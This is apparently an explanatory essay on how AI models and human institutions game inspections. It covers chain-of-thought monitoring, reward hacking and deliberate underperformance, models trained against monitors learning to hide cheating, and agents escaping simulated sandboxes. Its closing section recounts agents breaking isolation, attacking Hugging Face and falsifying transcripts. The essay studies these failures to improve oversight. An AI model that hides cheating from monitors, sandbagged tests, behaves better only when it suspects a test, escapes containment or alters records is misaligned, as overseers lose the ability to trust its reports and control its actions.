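GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, did much better when it read only a model's reasoning than when it read only the actions and final answers. Reading everything generally worked best. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned longer, and monitorability was generally low when the monitor had only actions or short chains of thought. But OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that a model is trying to please its user.

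*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets, so other researchers can run the tests on any model whose reasoning they can see.

### Why reward hacking often shows in the code

OpenAI's overall result averages many kinds of behaviour, and in some of them the actions look innocent whatever the model was trying to do. One evaluation gives the model cybersecurity questions and tells it that it will not be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. A deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, but in one run the reasoning included the plan "So choose C to be wrong."

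A programming exploit is different because it usually has to be in the submitted code, or in some earlier action, to raise the score, so a monitor that understands the code can find it. This would explain why METR's monitors could detect reward hacking without the reasoning but had more trouble detecting sandbagging. Another possible reason is that MALT contains too few of the subtle hacks for which the reasoning would have helped most.

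OpenAI's training monitor, GPT-4o, had a harder task because it was reading the work of a model that was much better at programming. A stronger monitor might have gained less from the reasoning, so the comparison reflects GPT-4o's ability as much as where the evidence was.

### Cheating that models did not write about

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British institute AISI, gives a less favourable picture of written reasoning. It examined hacking exercises that set limits on what the model may do, and counted any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating. A language-model monitor read both the reasoning and the actions.

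Every model in the study tried to cheat in some runs. How often models tried did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and the institute thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

The models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their chain of thought. The monitor still caught these attempts, so the evidence must have been in the models' actions. The study could not count any attempts that left no recognisable sign in either place, and AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

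A model may also leave cheating out of its reasoning without trying to conceal it. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the action that counted as cheating. Searching the web for a solution, a common form of cheating in the study, takes little planning. A model might also fail to mention cheating because it misunderstood the rules.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that models leave out what they don't need to write. They trained models on mathematics problems that came with the correct answer as a hint. A monitor reading the reasoning did badly when the hint stated the answer directly. When the hint was a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model had to work it out in writing, and the monitor did much better as the calculations became more complicated.

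In other runs of the British study, the model did consider whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Reasoning like this is still very useful to a monitor.

Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check. They did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely thought it was allowed. OpenAI's o3 had been more forthcoming with METR, but METR asked about a specific plan to cheat, and that is an easier question to answer than a general one about suspicious behaviour.

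Follow-up questions may still be worth asking, because a model also reasons before it answers them. OpenAI asked questions such as whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way, then showed the monitor both the new reasoning and the answer. Monitorability improved, especially when the model had originally reasoned little, but it improved less when the monitor saw only the answer. These preliminary results suggest that a model's reasoning before a denial can be more informative than the denial itself.

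### Detecting a shortcut from how early the answer is ready

If a model uses a leaked answer and then writes convincing working, both its reasoning and its final answer may look sound. Wang and colleagues therefore test how much of the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. A person who has already seen the answer to a hard problem can give it at once, while a person solving it honestly usually can't until near the end of the working.

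In Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation (TRACE), researchers cut off a finished chain of thought at several points. At each point, they make the model answer immediately and record the reward it earns. For mathematics, they average over five answers at each point. They then plot the reward against the share of the reasoning the model had available and calculate the area under the curve (AUC).

In this invented example, both models end with an answer that earns full reward.

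| Share of reasoning kept | Average reward, honest solution | Average reward, leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.325** | **0.975** |

A large area means the model could earn the reward early, without most of its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the model's average score before reinforcement learning, when they assume it was not yet hacking. They count a response as a hack if it scores above that threshold.

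The researchers tested TRACE on small language models trained on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as an identification number. In others, the grader accepted any negative number. They identified which responses were hacks by replacing the hint with a wrong one and checking whether the model still succeeded, or by marking the response again with a sound grader.

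TRACE improved F1 by over 65% in mathematics and over 30% in programming compared with the strongest monitor that read the reasoning. In one mathematics test, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. In the corresponding programming test, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. The monitors were language models with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming, much larger than the models they checked. Both methods judged the same responses, so F1 is a fair way to compare them. But hacks were common in these tests, and either method would have lower precision in a training run where hacks were rare.

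TRACE can also help find unknown loopholes. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the disguised answers. It did not find the loophole when they grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead.

TRACE works only if an honest solution requires written reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, a model may guess an answer and then justify it, so an early answer does not prove that it exploited a loophole. One small model in the programming experiments stopped writing any reasoning, which left TRACE and the monitor with nothing to examine. The loopholes were also simpler than most real ones, and the tasks ended in a single answer or program. The method would be harder to apply to an agent that takes hundreds of actions, because cutting its reasoning short also changes what it does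 next. An outside evaluator would need permission to interrupt and restart the model's reasoning, which is more access than many have.

### Why monitoring is getting harder

OpenAI's results at the end of 2025 were fairly reassuring. Monitorability had increased early in two of its large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. But *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for the British institute, predicted that oversight would get worse unless developers acted to preserve it. The report drew on interviews with 25 experts and described the chain of thought as the most informative signal available to monitors, but one under significant pressure.

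By December, AISI had evidence from its own pre-release tests of models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

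Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. This makes them harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Some changes to the model's architecture have the same effect. Developers are unlikely to avoid lowering perplexity, because better prediction generally makes models more capable. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and monitorability and calls on every leading developer to publish its own figures.

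Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about their own reasoning, and considered this good news for monitoring. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

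The evidence on what causes this is mixed. The March study found that models had less control after more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. But Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. The British institute's tests also suggest that control is still limited. Recent models left specified content out of their reasoning more reliably than older ones, but had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words.

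Neither ability shows that a model is hiding anything. A model may solve a problem without writing out its reasoning because it finds the problem easy, and the tests of control measure what models do when instructed. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they still expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

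The British institute gathered more direct evidence by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandboxes, recent models escaped unnoticed more often than earlier ones, but the monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Watching actions is therefore an imperfect substitute for reading reasoning, and it may be getting worse at catching simple misbehaviour.

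Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If a monitor's recall fell from 80% to 40%, a model that misbehaved just as often would produce half as many correct flags. Someone would have to measure the monitor's recall on each model to tell the difference.

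Developers can preserve some monitorability by using a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. OpenAI found that the smaller model can perform almost as well and is easier to monitor. However, it needs more computing power to reach the same level and may take longer to answer, which is expensive for a company handling millions of requests. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a "monitorability tax".

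Training may also make a model's written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor's verdicts. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative. It is not yet known whether it would work as well on the most capable models.

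### Which failures need the reasoning

A model's actions are usually enough to reveal misbehaviour when it has to do something unusual to raise its score. Its written reasoning matters more when the misbehaviour is holding back, or when the same action could have an innocent purpose.

| Failure | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|
| Changing tests, copying a solution or inventing results | Actions and submitted work |
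| Hiding an exploit in complicated code | Submitted code, with the reasoning as a guide |
| Deliberately performing badly | Reasoning |
| Giving an answer to please the user | Reasoning, or the same question with the user's opinion changed |
| Using a leaked answer and writing plausible working | TRACE, or the same question with a wrong hint |

The last two rows include experiments because a transcript may not contain the answer. Changing the hint shows whether the model relied on it, even if the model never mentions it.

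Reasoning can also help to distinguish gaming from an honest mistake. METR could not tell whether some models had used forbidden programming operations on purpose or had forgotten the instruction. If a model's reasoning repeats the rule just before the model breaks it, the model is unlikely to have forgotten it. If the reasoning does not mention the rule, either explanation is still possible.

As models' written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, the failures most affected are those that show mainly in the reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. An evaluator who sees only a model's actions may therefore still catch many of the exploits that inflate its score, but is much less likely to notice that it scored low on purpose. This matters most in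 tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring.

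## When inspection results become a target

An inspection is informative partly because nobody gains by influencing its result. Once a bonus or a training reward depends on the result, a person or a model can earn it either by doing better work or by making bad work look good to the inspector. The reward encourages both, and which one it produces depends largely on which is easier.

Suppose a company has 100 branches, and 30 of them serve customers badly. Its inspectors pass every good branch and catch 80% of the bad ones, so 76 branches pass, including 6 bad ones. The company then pays branches a bonus for passing. No branch improves, but the bad ones learn to recognise the inspectors, who now catch only 20% of them. The pass rate rises to 94%, and 24 of the branches that pass are bad. If the bonus had instead led 20 bad branches to improve, and inspectors still caught 80% of the other 10,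 the pass rate would have been almost the same, at 92%. The company could not tell from the pass rate whether the bad branches had improved or had learned to recognise the inspectors.

### Test letters in the US mail

In the 1990s, the US Postal Service paid the accounting firm Price Waterhouse to test the speed of first-class mail. The firm had people post test letters in ordinary collection boxes, and others recorded when the letters arrived. A third of the award in the Postal Service's incentive pay programme depended on the score for overnight mail, which had a target of 92%.

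An audit from April 1998, in USPS's *Redacted Inspection Service and Inspector General Audit Reports*, reported that the overnight score then rose from about 87% in the financial year 1996 to more than 92% in 1998. Scores for two- and three-day mail, which did not count towards the award, fell slightly.

Staff could tell which mail might contain test letters without recognising the letters themselves, because Price Waterhouse tested only some areas of the country and its letters always started in collection boxes. In one of the eight measured districts that the auditors visited, carriers sorted misdirected mail that might include a test first and took it out the same day, while other misdirected mail could wait until the next day. In three districts, staff made second deliveries to an address only for mail that might include a test. Two more districts had signs for keeping such mail separate.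 Local managers said staff had separated it during the two quarters that determined the bonus and stopped when the next quarter began.

Some of the effort probably sped up the mail. In the nine districts visited, collection hours rose 47.6% in measured cities between 1995 and 1997, and 6.0% in other cities. But the Postal Service presented the score as a measure of national performance. When Price Waterhouse ran the same test in one region's unmeasured postal codes, 87% of overnight mail arrived on time, about five percentage points less than in the measured cities. Part of that gap may predate the bonus, since nobody had run a comparable test there before. The auditors also chose their sites by judgment, not at random, so their counts do not show how common the practices were nationally.

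Another USPS review, based on work in September 1998, covers similar complaints from South Florida. Managers there had set up a separate stream for likely test mail and had staff sort some of it by hand.

People may also interfere with a covert test when no bonus depends on it. Between August 2003 and May 2004, control-room staff at San Francisco's airport used surveillance cameras to follow undercover security testers and told checkpoint staff what the testers looked like. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) does not link this to pay. The warnings stopped after an employee refused to give them. Until then, the test results could have hidden a need for more training, more staff or better equipment.

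### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. A private auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution risks losing a customer.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

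Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. Staff from independent engineering colleges also repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit.

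In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late that year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, where auditors had no warning that this could happen. For airborne particles, the auditors had placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. The pattern was similar across all the pollutants.

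| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to the re-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

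A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties. Slightly dirty plants had little to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit. It did so in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

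The size of the reduction is uncertain. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it, and limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but call these figures far from definitive.

The second-year bonus rewarded auditors for the result of an inspection, as the postal bonus had rewarded staff for the speed of test letters. But the auditors' bonus seems to have made them more honest. When it began, the pollution they reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the trend and the other plants. Auditors did not know which readings the colleges would repeat and could not influence the colleges' results, so the easiest way to match them was to measure properly. Postal staff could raise their score more easily, by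 giving likely test mail special treatment.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers think some of the changes would have achieved little alone. Without re-checks, for example, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. The trial also lasted only two years, and the people doing the re-checks might eventually have started colluding with auditors.

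### Adding a monitor to the reward

While OpenAI's most advanced model was training, Baker and colleagues used a monitor's flags to find bugs for engineers to fix. In a second experiment, they made the monitor part of the reward.

The researchers trained a less advanced model on the same kind of programming task and deliberately left a loophole. They told the model not to change the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. They counted a run as cheating if the program passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This check did not depend on the monitor, so it could reveal what the monitor missed. It covered only one kind of cheating, although that was the kind the model learned most easily.

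When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more often, but it wrote openly about doing so. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost all of the cheating.

The researchers then trained a model that earned the reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. At first, it solved more tasks honestly than the other model and cheated no more often. At the end of training, it still solved more tasks honestly, and it cheated less than the other model. But it still cheated in a substantial share of runs, and its reasoning in those runs looked innocent. The monitor now caught almost none of the cheating, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the cheating had almost stopped.

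A developer can keep the early benefit by stopping in time only if they can measure cheating without the monitor. Baker and colleagues could do this only because they had planted the loophole themselves. In ordinary training, a developer may not know when the monitor has stopped working.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in practice. The monitor could not see the model's actions. If it could, it would have had a good chance of noticing the changed tests. Models may also find it hard to carry out more complicated exploits without reasoning about them openly, although Baker and colleagues expect this to get easier as models improve.

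Developers can also use a monitor after training, by rejecting flagged solutions and having the model try again. The researchers simulated this with up to 32 attempts per task. Midway through training, the model trained without the monitor often produced no solution that the monitor accepted, but few of its accepted solutions involved cheating. The model trained against the monitor could always get a solution accepted, but from about a quarter of the way through training, the share of its accepted solutions that involved cheating rose quickly.

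### When training damages the reasoning

Grading a model's reasoning does not always make the reasoning less informative. The effect depends mainly on whether the text that earns a reward can still describe what the model is doing.

Rewarding a model for how it writes its reasoning can hide cheating from a monitor when one part of the reward favours cheating and another penalises writing about it. A model that cheats and accurately describes doing so cannot earn both parts. A penalty for long reasoning can create a similar conflict if the model needs more space than the penalty allows. A reward for writing in capital letters creates no conflict, because the model can still write in capitals that it plans to cheat. Rewarding correct steps in a mathematical argument may even help, because writing the right steps makes the right answer more likely.

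Experiments on two tasks fit this account. Models tracked a series of coin flips in one task and wrote code containing a back door in the other. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they did not. Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to learn, which may explain why some other studies found no damage. A short training run could therefore look safe even if a longer one would damage monitorability.

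### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had broken this policy by mistake. A new automated system found the error in training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. The error did not affect GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

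The AI safety group Redwood Research saw an early draft of OpenAI's report and assessed its evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had shown that seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. Its measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on monitorability, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

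This evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but a small or narrow one could have gone undetected. Graders that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs. In a hypothetical example from Redwood Research, the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those runs and receives a lower score each time. It might learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stays the same.

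That would involve about 15 runs per million. The review puts the share ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. It argues that OpenAI's training may be so extensive that even a tiny share of it exceeds the training in most published experiments on the subject. The corrected share weakens this argument but does not refute it, because OpenAI has not published how much training it did.

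OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one involved more affected runs than any released model had, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI checked did not change substantially. Other properties might change sooner, such as how often a model mentions a rare but worrying intention. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that its evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern from the error. The reviewer also sees a roughly 3% chance that the error taught the models to leave out worrying goals or similar information. These judgments are personal and depend partly on trusting OpenAI not to have withheld unfavourable results.

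Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error let graders see the model's reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training runs. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Direct inspection could have caught this with little effort. Redwood Research suggests looking at 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. When an error affects 8% of runs, the chance of missing it in 100 examples is about one in 4,000. An earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's runs, so 100 random examples would have had at most a 1% chance of revealing it. An automated test could cover far more runs by changing only the reasoning and checking whether the score changes.

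Preventing these accidents would not remove all the pressure on a model's reasoning. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, so a new model may inherit uninformative reasoning. Training that grades only the final answer can also affect how the model reasons. Redwood Research thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accident.

### Fixing only what the monitor finds

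When a monitor finds an exploit, fixing the environment is much safer than penalising the flagged runs. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 100 runs, and the monitor flags the 95 in which the model writes about it. If the developer penalises those 95, the other five still get the full reward, so training favours cheating that the model does not write about. If the developer closes the loophole, the exploit gets no reward in any run, including the five that the monitor missed.

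Training still rewards any exploit that the monitor doesn't detect. Baker and colleagues saw no sign that this had made models harder to monitor, but Redwood Research warns that when developers select against the reward hacking they observe, they may push models towards misbehaviour that is more likely to go undetected.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the effect would be hard to detect. A developer could read random runs, whether or not the monitor had flagged them, and check whether the monitor caught a smaller share of the exploits as engineers fixed more loopholes. But if only 0.1% of runs still contained an exploit, finding 20 examples would mean reading about 20,000 runs. At ten minutes each, that would take about two working years.

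Planted loopholes, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, take less work to check, but they show only whether the monitor can still detect exploits of that kind. A developer also has to keep the results of such checks out of training and avoid using them to choose between model versions, or the checks become targets too.

Changing an inspection to stop one kind of gaming can create an opportunity for another. Price Waterhouse used to post some test letters after the last scheduled collection, assuming the Postal Service would pick them up the next day. But in six of the eight measured districts, collectors came more than an hour late, so they could pick up these letters the same evening and gain an extra day to deliver them. Price Waterhouse responded by posting no test letters after 4:30 p.m., which greatly reduced the number that gained a day. Staff could then process mail from later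 collections last, knowing it contained no tests. The auditors warned of this but did not report seeing it, and the Postal Service agreed to allow later posting again.

The Postal Service also planned to extend the test to almost every postal code. Managers would then have less reason to favour the measured areas, but auditors would lose the unmeasured areas they had used for comparison.

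## Behaviour under observation and altered records

Postal workers gave special treatment to mail they thought was probably a test, because a bonus depended on its speed. People may also change what they do simply because someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. An inspector can describe a visit accurately and still be wrong about what happens the rest of the time. Inspectors who work from records avoid this problem, but someone may have altered the records.

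### Hand washing with and without an auditor

Hospitals usually measure hand hygiene by sending an auditor to a ward to watch whether staff clean their hands when they should, but this doesn't show what they do when the auditor is elsewhere. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic system that recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers on two transplant wards for eight months. The hospital's auditors wore electronic tags, so the researchers knew which dispensers were within an auditor's sight. Neither the staff nor the auditors knew the purpose of the study.

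| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| Same dispensers, in an earlier week | 1.07 |
| Same dispensers, 1–5 minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |

Use of the same dispensers rose two and a half times within minutes of the auditor's arrival (last row), so the gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be explained by auditors choosing to stand in busy places. The increase occurred in the hallways, and Srigley and colleagues found no significant change inside patient rooms.

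*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports how often people in a São Paulo intensive care unit cleaned their hands and how often they should have, which a dispenser count alone does not show. When human observers and an electronic system counted at the same time, the observers recorded 64.7% compliance and the system 70.6%. With no observer present, round-the-clock electronic monitoring recorded 40.3%. The system had not been stricter than the human observers, so the drop probably reflects a real change in behaviour. Some of the drop may be due to the time of day, because the lower figure includes nights.

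In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found about 2.5 times as much hand cleaning in the room nearest the auditor, but the increase did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

Hiding the auditor is difficult. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, a member of one hospital's infection-prevention staff describes a nurse walking into a room to warn colleagues that auditors were outside. At hospitals that used students as auditors, staff recognised them after about a month. In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, observers had a cover story and each session was limited to 15 minutes, because earlier work had found that hand hygiene began to improve after about 15 minutes of observation.

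An observer can also stay until people get used to being watched. This suits a manager on a gemba walk better, since staff already know who the manager is. But staff may take a long time to relax around someone who can affect their pay.

### Deaths during hospital inspections

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Its inspectors watch how staff handle everything from medicines to clinical notes, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, examined whether patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, fared differently during these visits. They compared 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks at 1,984 hospitals with about 1.46 million admissions in the three weeks before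 and after.

Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated a fall of 0.12 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.22. That is about 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted in inspection weeks, though the number could be from about 25 to 540. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted fall was 0.38 points, also with a wide range.

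Hospitals could not choose the inspection dates, and the patients were similar in both periods. The researchers also shuffled the dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but nobody knows what staff did differently. Infections and the other safety measures in the study did not change significantly. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suspect clinicians were generally more vigilant, and that the effect disappeared soon after the inspectors left.

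Unannounced inspections keep a hospital from preparing, but staff can still react once the inspectors are inside. The size of the reaction depends on the behaviour. Judging these hospitals by their inspection weeks would have underestimated mortality by less than 2%, whereas hand-hygiene auditors saw more than twice the normal rate of hand cleaning. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* notes that the observer effect is larger when compliance is normally low and easy to improve. Cleaning one's hands takes seconds, while a patient's survival is harder to change quickly because it depends on the illness and on many people's work.

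Announced walks are better at finding problems than at confirming that there are none. Staff can prepare for the visit and may behave differently while being watched, so seeing a task done properly is weak evidence that they normally do it that way. Seeing it done badly is much stronger evidence of a problem, because packers who skip the scale in front of a manager probably skip it at least as often when alone. Staff also cannot fix some physical problems, such as a cramped medication room, just for the visit. Where machines keep automatic records, the manager can compare the hour of the visit with the same hour on other days, much as Srigley and colleagues did with the dispensers.

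Patients benefited from how hospitals reacted to inspections. *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the Joint Commission urged hospitals to find out what they do differently during inspections and keep doing it all year.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, a capability called evaluation awareness. They may not mention the difference or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best classifier for each model would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they use it.

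Models' awareness of being evaluated seems to be increasing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Anthropic looks for this awareness in transcripts of its automated safety audits, using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher means that awareness appeared to influence a specific choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

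cheema complains that Anthropic does not say whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how far to adjust the audit's results. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said that it was in a test.

The evidence on whether observation changes models' behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' behaviour changed little when they said they were in a test. But a newer model may be different. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered a chance to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable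 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

If this pattern is common, the measured cheating rate can fall without the model becoming more honest. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs when it does not suspect a test and in 7% when it does. If it recognises 70% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of about 15%. If a later version recognises every test but is otherwise the same, they will measure 7%, although it will cheat just as often in real use.

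Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that found a gap in the opposite direction. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

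The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because some of them took the warning for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and models may have guessed the purpose more easily in scenarios that were also easier to handle.

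Nurses know what a hand-hygiene auditor wants to see, so their behaviour shifts in a predictable direction. A model may misjudge what a test is looking for, so its score can be too low as well as too high. More realistic tests should reduce the error, but OpenAI warns that a scenario that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

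### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

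METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research reconstructed what happened. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

At first, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They found the agents behind only three of the messages. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much broader set, which included any ExploitGym run from that week whose transcript mentioned the main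 message board.

The investigators repeated the check with 100 new messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. With only one message unexplained, agents outside the collection probably wrote no more than about 5% of the messages. The team did not learn until this repeat check that agents had successfully falsified parts of some transcripts.

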